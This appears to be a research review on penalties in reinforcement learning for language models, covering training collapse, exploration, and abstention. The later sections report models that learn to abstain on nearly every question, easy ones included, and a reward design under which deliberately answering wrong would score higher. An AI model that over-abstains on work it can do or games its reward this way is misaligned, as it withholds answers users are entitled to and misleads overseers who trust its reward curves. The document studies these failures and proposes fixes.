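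In one experiment, the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 was trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With one GRPO update per batch, the reward rose at first but collapsed within 800 steps, and the model drifted far from its starting point. With an added KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), the reward still fell to zero around step 900. A smaller Qwen model trained on mathematics with one update per batch also deteriorated sharply late in training.

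Their remedy, likelihood-gated policy optimisation (LGPO), discards every response, right or wrong, whose average log-probability per token is above −0.15 (a typical token probability of about 0.86). With LGPO, the Countdown run stayed stable for all 800 steps.

They tried several weaker gates on the same task, apparently with two updates per batch, which is their default for Countdown. LGPO uses no importance ratio and no clipping, so the gate was the only brake:

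- Discarding confident responses only if they had a positive advantage still ended in collapse.
- Discarding random responses at the same rate led to collapse within 100 steps.
- Discarding only some of the confident responses also led to collapse, which came sooner when more of them stayed in.

The first result suggests that penalties on confident responses are part of the problem, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because that version of the gate removed very little. Of all the tokens in the full LGPO run, the gate removed 1.5% that had a positive advantage and 11.1% that had a negative one. (Another 12.1% had an advantage of zero and would have had no direct effect.) A more informative test would discard confident responses only when they are penalised, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

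They justify the gate with a theorem. If training changes the probability $p$ of one outcome by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

For the same $\delta$, this is about 25 times as large at $p=0.99$ as at $p=0.5$. However, an ordinary gradient step produces a much smaller $\delta$ at $p=0.99$, because the gradient of a nearly certain token is tiny. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Adam, the standard optimiser, compensates by making step size largely independent of gradient size. That seems doubtful as a full explanation, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient after adding up the whole batch, so confident tokens would still contribute little compared with uncertain ones.

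Their other hypothesis is that penalising the correct steps in a failed response may weaken skills the model already has. This is closer to the account of the search agents.

GRPO's scaling could make this worse. When one answer in eight is wrong, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give it −0.875. Zhang and colleagues found that with two updates per batch and no clipping, GRPO became unstable but Dr. GRPO did not. After 300 steps, Dr. GRPO's reward was 0.73 without clipping and 0.74 with it. They attribute its stability to its smaller updates, though 300 steps may be too few to rule out a later collapse.

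The Countdown collapse also shows what can happen without limits on policy updates, since clipping was inactive and the main run had no KL penalty. When Zhang and colleagues made 8 or 16 updates per batch, GRPO with working clipping stayed stable over the 400 and 800 steps they report, even though its samples were staler. A related method with neither ratios nor clipping collapsed after 120 to 180 steps unless they added a strong KL penalty. Fresh samples therefore did not make up for the missing clipping and KL penalty. They did not try fresh samples with all negative advantages removed, so it is unknown whether the model would have collapsed in that case.

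### Shared warning signs, conflicting diagnoses

In each case, the model's probabilities shifted before or as the reward collapsed. In the search agents, correct responses lost probability for about 60 steps while the reward still rose. With very stale samples, penalised tokens became far less likely than when the old model generated them. On Countdown, the model moved far from the reference model. A developer can monitor all three changes, but the importance ratio, which measures the second, gives no warning when there is only one update per batch.

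Entropy is harder to interpret. It rose sharply before the search agents collapsed, whereas on Countdown it fell faster under GRPO than under LGPO. High entropy doesn't always indicate instability, either. With 16 updates per batch on Countdown, GRPO ended at 2.21 and LGPO at 0.80, and both runs were stable. An alarm triggered by entropy moving in only one direction could easily miss a collapse or go off during a stable run.

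The main disagreement is about which failed responses cause collapse. Deng and colleagues blame those with low probability, while Zhang and colleagues blame those with high probability. When Zhang and colleagues also discarded responses with a typical token probability below 0.6, the reward after 500 steps was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary gate. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since search results lower the probability of whatever the agent writes next. Both groups suspect that GRPO punishes correct steps inside failed responses, but they would protect different steps. When the model is nearly certain of a step, $\alpha$ is close to zero, so NTHR would tend to keep a penalty that LGPO removes.

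Clipping and a KL penalty don't always prevent collapse. The search agents collapsed despite training with a clip range of 0.2, two updates per batch and a KL coefficient of 0.001. On Countdown, GRPO with the same number of updates and working clipping stayed stable for 500 steps without a KL penalty.

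## Do penalties reduce exploration or preserve it?

A model explores well if repeated attempts at a problem produce different approaches and at least one of them works. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 counts a problem as solved even if 255 attempts fail.

Some experiments have found that penalties preserve the variety of a model's outputs, and others have found that they destroy it. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments penalize different tokens and use samples of different ages.

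### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the training signal into two parts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the loss for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

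They trained one model only on successes (the first sum) and another only on failures (the second), and compared the two with models trained by PPO and GRPO. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math and used the 7,500 training problems of MATH. The table gives the results in per cent, based on 256 answers to each test problem.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC 2023 pass@1 | AMC 2023 pass@256 |
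|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

The failure-only run never reinforced a correct answer, yet its pass@1 came close to that of PPO and GRPO, and its pass@256 never fell below the untrained model's. The success-only run had a similar pass@1, but by k = 16 its pass@k had fallen below the untrained model's on all three benchmarks. Entropy stayed near the untrained model's level when training used only failures, dropped quickly when it used only successes, and fell more gradually under PPO and GRPO.

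At k = 256, failure-only training beat the untrained model only on AIME 2025, where the gain from 46.7% to 53.3% is two of 30 problems. All the runs included a small entropy bonus, which rewards a more spread-out distribution and may have helped keep entropy up.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, switching off its "thinking mode" for long reasoning. On MATH, failure-only training reached 94.0% at pass@1 and 98.0% at pass@64, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. With thinking mode on, the model scored 94.5% and 97.8% without this training, so both methods mostly recovered an ability it already had. Success-only training failed to recover it and made pass@k clearly worse on MATH and AMC.

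### Why the two halves differ

The two halves, rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones, use the same loss apart from a constant, because the total probability of wrong answers is 1 minus the total probability of correct ones. On fresh samples, they produce the same average update, apart from the effect of averaging over responses of different lengths. The difference in variety must therefore come from the individual updates.

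Suppose a model gives two correct answers, A and B, with probability 0.3 each, and a wrong answer, C, with probability 0.4. With a step size of 1, reinforcing a sampled A raises its probability to 0.55 and lowers B's to 0.20, although B is also correct. Penalising a sampled C raises A and B to 0.39 each. Averaged over all possible draws, both methods change the logits by +0.12 for A, +0.12 for B and −0.24 for C. But when a run reinforces only correct answers, drawing A first makes the model more likely to draw A again, so chance can decide which correct answer the model keeps producing. Chung and colleagues found this committal behaviour in bandits, and it probably explains much of the lost variety in the success-only runs.

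Penalties can reduce exploration when the model trains on old samples. In Arnal and colleagues' theorem about training on fixed data, raising the baseline, and so penalising more, made the model drop one of two correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation, at the level of single tokens. Penalties hardly change the probability of tokens that the model is almost sure to produce, so basic grammar survives. They shift probability from other penalised tokens towards alternatives that were already likely. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

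Their derivation scales each penalty by the token's probability, as some analyses discussed earlier do, but the algorithm they ran does not. Their explanation therefore leaves out the strong penalties on rare tokens that other researchers blame for falling entropy.

### How long failure-only training works

The protection wears off. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of failure-only steps. They therefore add back a little reinforcement, in a method called Weighted-REINFORCE:

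$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{W}}(\theta) = -\lambda\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The late decline did not appear with this loss. Pass@1 on MATH rose to 76.6%, matching PPO, and pass@256 was 96.7%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 reached 56.7%, one more problem solved than when training on failures alone. Le Roux and colleagues arrived at nearly the same balance on old data, where a baseline of 0.8 gave penalties nine times the weight of reinforcement.

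Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that the results of failure-only training depend heavily on the starting model. They trained three models for 300 steps without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The comparison was DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit.

- With Qwen2.5-Math, either half alone increased the reward, but using both worked better. Failure-only training matched DAPO at pass@32 on this model only.
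- With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, either half alone made the model worse, and the damage grew over time.
- With the base version of Qwen3-8B, failure-only training made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters. Success-only training taught the model to guess answers without working them out, and the reward dropped sharply before recovering.

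The failure-only runs scored higher on validation problems than the success-only runs, even though their training reward grew more slowly or fell faster.

Tang and colleagues also combined reinforcement with penalties on Qwen2.5-Math and varied their weights. The ratio of the weights mattered much more than their absolute size, and validation accuracy was best when reinforcement had half the weight of penalties. Weighted-REINFORCE favors penalties much more strongly, with a ratio of one to ten. In their tests, it beat DAPO by about one percentage point on average for all three models.

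Hu and colleagues' failed run, with rewards of 0 and −1, also trained only on failures, but it used a single answer per update and models that rarely got the problem right.

### When only rejections are reliable

Failure-only training has a more practical use when a checker can recognise some wrong answers but can't confirm right ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming problem with only a few public tests. A program that fails one is certainly wrong, but a program that passes them all may still have bugs. When Qwen3-4B wrote programs for the CodeContests benchmark, the public tests rejected 91% of the wrong ones, but 21% of the programs that passed were still wrong, and ordinary GRPO reinforces those along with the correct ones.

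Their method, negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO), penalises rejected responses and reinforces nothing. For a group of $G$ responses, of which $c$ pass the check, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NOPO}} = \frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\ \text{rejected}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(y_i).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}$ is the loss from negative preference optimisation, the unlearning method described earlier, whose penalty shrinks as a response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The factor $c/G$ removes groups in which every response failed. Such a group has no correct response to indicate where the lost probability should go, so the model might shift it to other wrong responses.

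A group-mean baseline produces the same factor. When rewards are 1 and 0 and $c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of exactly $-c/G$. At the start of training, NOPO therefore applies the same penalties as GRPO without standard-deviation normalization, but it does not reinforce correct answers.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the public tests and evaluated it on the full test suites. The table shows the results in per cent. It includes a method that doesn't use the tests and only trains the model to have lower entropy.

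| Training | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@16 | CodeContests pass@512 | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@16 | LiveCodeBench pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| Entropy minimisation | 25.1 | 40.9 | 51.5 | 25.7 | 35.3 | 43.4 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
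| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

The untrained model solved 122 of the 239 CodeContests problems at least once in 512 attempts. After NOPO it solved 160, including 120 of the original 122. This is stronger evidence than the two extra AIME problems. But GRPO was far better on the first attempt, especially on CodeContests.

The models in these runs were tested on the same problems they trained on, although they never trained on the hidden tests. The benefit did carry over to other problems. After training on CodeContests with NOPO, the model averaged 29.5% at pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks, compared with 23.7% before training and 23.3% after training with GRPO.

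The runs were also short, at most 150 steps. Xu and colleagues warn that long training dominated by penalties may make entropy diverge, and they evaluated the last checkpoint saved before entropy diverged. So the results show how much penalties can help before performance declines, and a developer would have to monitor training to decide when to stop.

### Likely tokens and rare tokens

The strongest evidence that penalties reduce exploration comes from training on old samples. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *BAPO* that entropy fell faster and GRPO became less stable as the samples got older. They then varied the two clipping limits separately. Raising the upper limit, which lets reinforced tokens gain more probability, improved performance and slowed the fall in entropy. Lowering the lower limit, which lets penalties continue on tokens that have already become less likely and tend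 to be rare, worsened performance and made entropy fall faster.

Their approximation for a small update explains both results:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t),\; A_t\,\mathcal{X}(y_t)\big).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{X}$ is 1 for tokens that still receive an update and 0 for those that clipping has stopped. Entropy falls when likely tokens have higher advantages than rare ones. Reinforcing a likely token or penalising a rare one lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare token or penalising a likely one raises it.

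BAPO, short for balanced policy optimisation, adjusts the limits before every update. It calculates how much of the loss comes from reinforced tokens. If their share is below a target, it raises both limits in small steps, within set ranges, until the share reaches the target. A higher upper limit allows more reinforcement, and a higher lower limit stops penalties sooner, though a penalised token that has become more likely still receives its full penalty. BAPO did better than both GRPO and a fixed, higher upper limit at every level of staleness tested. Because BAPO moves both limits, these results don't show how much of the gain came from removing penalties.

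YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) made the opposite change in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* and also had problems. They trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, to answer questions that require searching through tables and text. When they set penalties to stop earlier as a token became less likely, entropy rose and training collapsed. Stricter limits also failed to stabilise runs with Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3.

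The two studies agree that more penalties on rare tokens lower entropy and fewer raise it. They disagree about whether lowering entropy helps, probably because their runs were failing in different ways. In Xi and colleagues' runs, entropy fell too far, whereas SmolLM3 was drifting into random text.

A sampled token counts as rare here if its probability is below $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p$ is the next-token distribution. YSS and colleagues prove that a small penalty on a rare token does not raise entropy, and that a penalty on the most likely token does not lower it. In the earlier four-token example, the threshold is 0.435, so even the second most likely token, at 0.25, is rare. A penalty on a token just above the threshold can also lower entropy. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, the threshold is about 0.391, yet penalising the token at 0.40 slightly lowers entropy.

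To test this, YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3 on mathematics four times, each time updating it on only one kind of token.

| Tokens used | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, reinforced | Fell | Stable, but stopped improving early |
| Rare, reinforced | Rose | Collapsed into random text |
| Likely, penalised | Rose | Collapsed into random text |
| Rare, penalised | Fell | Improved at first, then collapsed into confident, repetitive text |

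Tang and colleagues got the same changes in entropy with a less drastic test. They kept all the tokens and multiplied the advantages of the most or least likely 20% by 5 or by 0.2. Their method, A3PO, builds on this by giving extra weight early in training to rare tokens in correct answers and likely tokens in wrong ones. Its average score was 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points higher than the best competing method's on each of their three models. The extra weight has to shrink during training because performance collapsed when it was kept too long.

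The distinction between likely and rare tokens explains the clipping experiments well, but not why training on failures preserves more variety than training on successes. On fresh samples, the two methods have the same average update, so a small step has the same average effect on entropy. The distinction also doesn't show whether the tokens that gain probability are any good.

### Training on successes without losing variety

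If penalties on likely and on rare tokens can both end in collapse, one option is to drop penalties altogether. YSS and colleagues do this in winner advantage policy optimisation (WAPO). It keeps GRPO's importance ratios and group baseline but sets every negative advantage to zero, and maximises

$$\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j} \max(A_i,0)\,\min(\rho_{ij},\,1+\varepsilon),$$

where $j$ runs over the tokens of response $i$ and $T$ is the maximum response length. Dividing by a fixed length keeps short correct answers from getting extra weight per token.

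On two question-answering benchmarks, WAPO had the best pass@k of the methods tested for all three model families, although the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that training this way should have greatly reduced the model's variety. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved 76.7% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts with WAPO, 70.0% with GRPO and 80.0% with DAPO. GRPO was well ahead of WAPO on the first attempt (45.1% against 36.4%). All these gaps amount to only a few problems, because the set has 30. The comparison shows that WAPO kept about as much variety as the other training methods, but not whether it kept all the variety the model started with, because there is no AIME score for the untrained models.

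WAPO's baseline probably explains part of the difference between WAPO and plain success-only training. If a model solves a problem with probability $q$, a correct answer has an advantage of about $1-q$, so reinforcement weakens as the problem becomes easier. Zhu and colleagues gave every correct answer the same weight, even when all eight answers were correct, so random variation in sampling could keep shifting probability towards one correct solution over another.

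The average update on one problem, with rewards of 1 and 0 and the mean as baseline, splits neatly:

$$\nabla q \;=\; \underbrace{(1-q)\,\nabla q}_{\text{successes}} \;+\; \underbrace{q\,\nabla q}_{\text{failures}}.$$

WAPO keeps the first term, which is largest relative to the total on hard problems. NOPO starts from the second, which dominates on problems the model usually solves. Both push in the same direction on average, so it can't be generally true that penalties preserve variety or that reinforcement destroys it.

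WAPO was most useful where other methods collapsed. On OTT-QA, the search task over tables and text, Qwen3-4B answered 37.4% of questions correctly with WAPO and 27.6% with the next best method, while DAPO failed within 100 steps. On the NuminaMath problems, WAPO trailed the best alternative by 1.2 to 3.2 points for all three models. The comparison may overstate the danger of penalties in general, because YSS and colleagues got their best GRPO results with a clip range so wide that it never stopped a penalty, and all their runs updated only a small set of added weights.

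### Is entropy a fair measure of exploration?

Entropy also rises when a model starts to write nonsense, so higher entropy doesn't always mean more exploration. SmolLM3's entropy rose when the model collapsed into random text.

Measures of novelty have the same weakness. Tang and colleagues counted the short word sequences in the model's answers that had never appeared earlier in training, and took them as a sign that it was discovering new reasoning. Failure-only training produced the most new sequences. But garbled text also contains new sequences, so the count can't distinguish a new method of proof from noise.

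Lower entropy also does not always mean that the model can solve fewer problems. In the experiments on Qwen2.5-Math, GRPO reduced entropy considerably, yet the model solved one more AIME problem in 256 attempts than it did before training. In the programming experiments, training directly for lower entropy slightly raised pass@512, although it hardly changed the model's accuracy.

Pass@k is a better measure because it counts only correct answers, but lucky guesses can still raise it when answers are short. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that spreads 256 guesses widely will get some problems right without sound reasoning. A program that passes a full set of hidden tests is much harder to produce by accident, which is another reason to give the CodeContests results more weight.

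A high pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the correct answer. A developer with a reliable checker may choose NOPO, which solves 67.0% of the problems within 512 attempts. A user who asks once would be better off with GRPO, which solves 37.2% of the same problems on the first attempt, compared with 26.9% for NOPO.

### How far the results carry over

Almost all the evidence that penalties preserve variety comes from Qwen models. Zhu and colleagues name this as a limitation and recommend Weighted-REINFORCE for models that start out strong. Xu and colleagues extend the finding to programming and logic puzzles, but they also use Qwen3. Even the three models in the sample-polarity study, which reacted so differently, are all Qwen models.

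The main test outside that family is less encouraging. When YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3 on failures alone, it learned quickly and then collapsed.

The effect of penalties depends on the starting model, because they shift probability toward answers it was already likely to give. Qwen2.5-Math solved 63% of MATH problems on the first attempt before training, so those answers usually included good ones. A model has few good alternatives on problems it fails nearly every time, and NOPO's results suggest that penalties on such problems do harm. On Qwen3-8B, applying the same penalties without the factor $c/G$, so that groups with no passing answer counted fully, lowered the average pass@16 over five benchmarks from 52.1% to 49.4%.

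## When do penalties make a model refuse, abstain or reason too briefly?

If training penalises wrong answers but not "I don't know", a model can avoid the penalty by abstaining on every question, including those it can solve. In safety training, it can avoid penalties by refusing. If developers reward short answers, the model may also cut out reasoning that it needs.

### When is it worth answering?

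Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

$$q-\lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q-\lambda .$$

This is positive only if $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, a condition called Chow's rule. The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.8 for λ = 4. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is therefore 0.4 when λ = 1 but −0.5 when λ = 4. With the usual rewards of 1 and 0 (λ = 0), guessing is never worse than abstaining.

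Researchers increasingly recommend such penalties to reduce confident false answers. But merely describing the penalty in the prompt has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for each wrong answer. The models still typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

Adding λ to every reward leaves GRPO's updates unchanged and gives 0 for an error, λ for abstaining and 1 + λ for a correct answer. Abstaining is then a guaranteed payment and answering is a gamble. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the expected advantages for a group of $n$ responses that includes $k$ abstentions, without division by the standard deviation:

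$$A_{\text{abstain}}=\frac{n-k}{n}\big(\lambda-(1+\lambda)q\big),\qquad A_{\text{answer}}=\frac{k}{n}\big((1+\lambda)q-\lambda\big).$$

With λ = 4, $q$ = 0.7 and two abstentions among eight responses, the expected advantage is +0.375 for each abstention and −0.125 for each answer. Training still reinforces the correct answers, but the penalties on the wrong ones outweigh this.

### One decision for every question

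Chow's rule applies to each question separately, but a model trained with these rewards may make much the same choice between answering and abstaining on all of them. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on grade-school mathematics for 100 steps. At the start, 70.1% of the answers it gave were correct. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty is 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. The table shows the results for penalties of 0.25, 0.8, 1.25 and 4 times that value.

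| Penalty λ | Chance of being right needed to answer | Test problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | 99% or more (two runs) |

With λ = 9.38, the model abstained even on problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With the two lowest penalties, it answered most of the problems on which its chance of being right was below the threshold. With λ = 2.93, it was somewhat more selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training and on 1% of the others.

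The λ = 2.93 run should have favoured abstaining, because the model's starting accuracy of 0.70 was below the required 0.75. But its accuracy passed 0.75 within 40 steps, while it was still answering. The model probably improved rather than just skipping hard problems, since accuracy rose by a similar amount with λ = 0.59, when it hardly ever abstained. With λ = 9.38, accuracy reached only 0.80 and 0.77 in the two runs, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

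Bottman and Oblomkov argue that whether a model keeps attempting problems depends on whether it improves enough before its attempts disappear. Their best evidence comes from logic puzzles in which the model received a guaranteed reward for an unproven claim rather than for "I don't know". They compared rewarding attempts that passed a check with rewarding attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. Improvement could therefore raise the reward only when attempts were checked. In nine such pairs of runs, attempts initially received less reward than the unproven claim. Five of the nine models with checked rewards kept making attempts, while all nine with random rewards stopped.

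This suggests starting with a mild penalty and raising it once the model is accurate enough to pass the new threshold. In the harder version of the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the model with a reward that made attempts worthwhile, then switched to the less favourable one. In three runs, the model kept giving the honest verdict on at least 67% of the relevant puzzles. Without the first stage, this share fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this schedule on abstention.

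### Why is it hard to recover from universal abstention?

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model that has stopped answering may not start again for a long time. In the simplest version of their theory, each question has one adjustable number $v$, and the model answers with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. If $v_0$ is the starting value and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty, training changes $v$ at the rate

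$$\dot v=\sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The bracket contains the expected reward for answering and the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model. The factor in front multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. A model that hardly ever answers therefore gets almost no reinforcement for correct answers, and the KL penalty hardly pulls it back.

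This factor alone doesn't make a model abstain on questions it can answer. Che and colleagues show that training would lead to Chow's rule if every question had its own $v$ and the KL penalty were weak. The collapse also requires that answering every question loses reward on average and that the questions share the features that control whether the model answers.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −λ, with λ = 4, and the model has a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. The expected reward for answering is 0.75 on the easy questions and −3 on the hard ones, so answering everything gives an average reward of −1.125. Making the model less likely to answer any question raises the average, even though it gives up reward on the easy questions. If this happens before the model learns to tell easy questions from hard ones, it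 will produce few answers to learn from.

The KL penalty is also too weak to rule out total abstention. If a model originally answers 88% of questions, switching to always abstaining produces a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With $\beta$ = 0.01, this reduces the reward by only 0.02, while answering 88% of the questions in the example reduces it by about 0.99. A KL penalty in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference model's outputs, would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero.

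As the model answers less often, its average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, and its distance from zero shrinks roughly as 1/t after t steps. A developer who looks only at the reward could mistake this collapse for steady improvement, so it is important to also track how often the model answers.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the threshold once answers are rare. If one response in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions, a correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, however large λ is. Every penalty then works like λ = 1, and the threshold moves to 0.5. A model with a 60% chance of being right would be pushed towards answering even with λ = 4, where it should abstain. (A group with no answers at all produces no reward gradient.)

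Che and colleagues tested the theory on trivia questions, using REINFORCE with a group baseline but without dividing by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model three times on a mix of easy and hard questions chosen so that answering everything would lose reward. The model's first token had to indicate either answering or refusing, so they could directly read the probability that it would answer.

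The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not part of the training. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to respond, the model still got 94 to 97% right. In a control experiment, the researchers removed only the reward updates from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that penalties on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

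A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it resumed answering between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, while the mean reached only 0.65. This was a single run, and few developers would keep training for thousands of steps in the hope of recovery. The experiments don't cover refusals that the model writes in its own words.

The proposed repair is to remove "I don't know" from training. The model has to answer every question and report its confidence $c$, and it earns

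$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer makes the system abstain only when people use it, whenever $c$ is below λ/(1+λ). The average gradient with respect to $c$ is $2(q-c)$, which pushes the reported confidence towards the true chance of being right and doesn't vanish when confidence is low.

The weight $\alpha$ on correctness must be greater than 1. With $\alpha$ = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports this accurately scores 0.79 on average. If it deliberately got every such question wrong and reported zero confidence, it would score 1. With $\alpha$ = 2, the honest attempt scores 1.39 and the deliberate failure still scores 1.

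With $\alpha$ = 2 on the same mix of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence was high enough to answer 78 to 81% of questions, up from 47% before training. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy. A small added component estimated confidence from the model's hidden state in these tests, so the results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words equally well.

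Mohamadi and colleagues compared their abstention training with a related method in which the model writes down its confidence. On competition mathematics, the two did equally well when errors weren't penalized, but abstention training scored higher when they were. Training a model to abstain can therefore work well, as long as abstention doesn't collapse.

### How do methods for training abstention compare?

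Four recent methods reward abstention in different ways. One is Reinforced Hesitation, by Mohamadi and colleagues. TruthRL (2025) uses a fixed penalty of 1, and *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) modifies it to account for each question's difficulty. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards the model for explaining what information is missing from an unanswerable question.

| Method | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
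|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reinforced Hesitation | 1 | −λ | 0 |
| TIAR | 1 | −1 | 0, with an adjusted advantage |
| Abstain-R1, answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Abstain-R1, unanswerable question | none exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1 with the right explanation |

Mohamadi and colleagues first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on logic puzzles. Without a penalty, it got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With the penalty λ between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%. The model abstained on roughly 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones, so it had learned to tell them apart.

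With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on 10% by step 300. Mohamadi and colleagues think the model was learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that it improved just in time to win the race described earlier. Both explanations could be true, and neither group tested which mattered more in this run.

The model trained with a penalty of λ = 20 ended up abstaining on everything, which earns a reward of 0. The model trained with λ = 10 did better, averaging 0.559 when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with the same penalty of 20. A developer who wants a very cautious model may therefore get better results by training it with a milder penalty than the one that applies in use.

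A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model was also trained on the harder problems in MATH. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Average score if an error costs 1 | Average score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | close to 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
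| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered correct answers by one percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed more errors but lowered correct answers by about 26 points. At least two thirds of the abstentions replaced answers that the model trained without a penalty would have got right. Such abstentions can still follow Chow's rule, under which a model facing a penalty of 10 should answer only if it has at least a 91% chance of being right.

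TruthRL's fixed penalty sets the threshold at 0.5, so answering every question loses reward only if the model is wrong more than half the time. Che and colleagues think this is one reason the penalty has not led to runaway refusal.

TIAR estimates the model's accuracy on each question, $\hat p$, from the answers in the group, leaving out the abstentions. After GRPO calculates the advantages, TIAR adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of every abstention. This discourages abstaining on questions the model usually gets right and encourages it on those it usually gets wrong.

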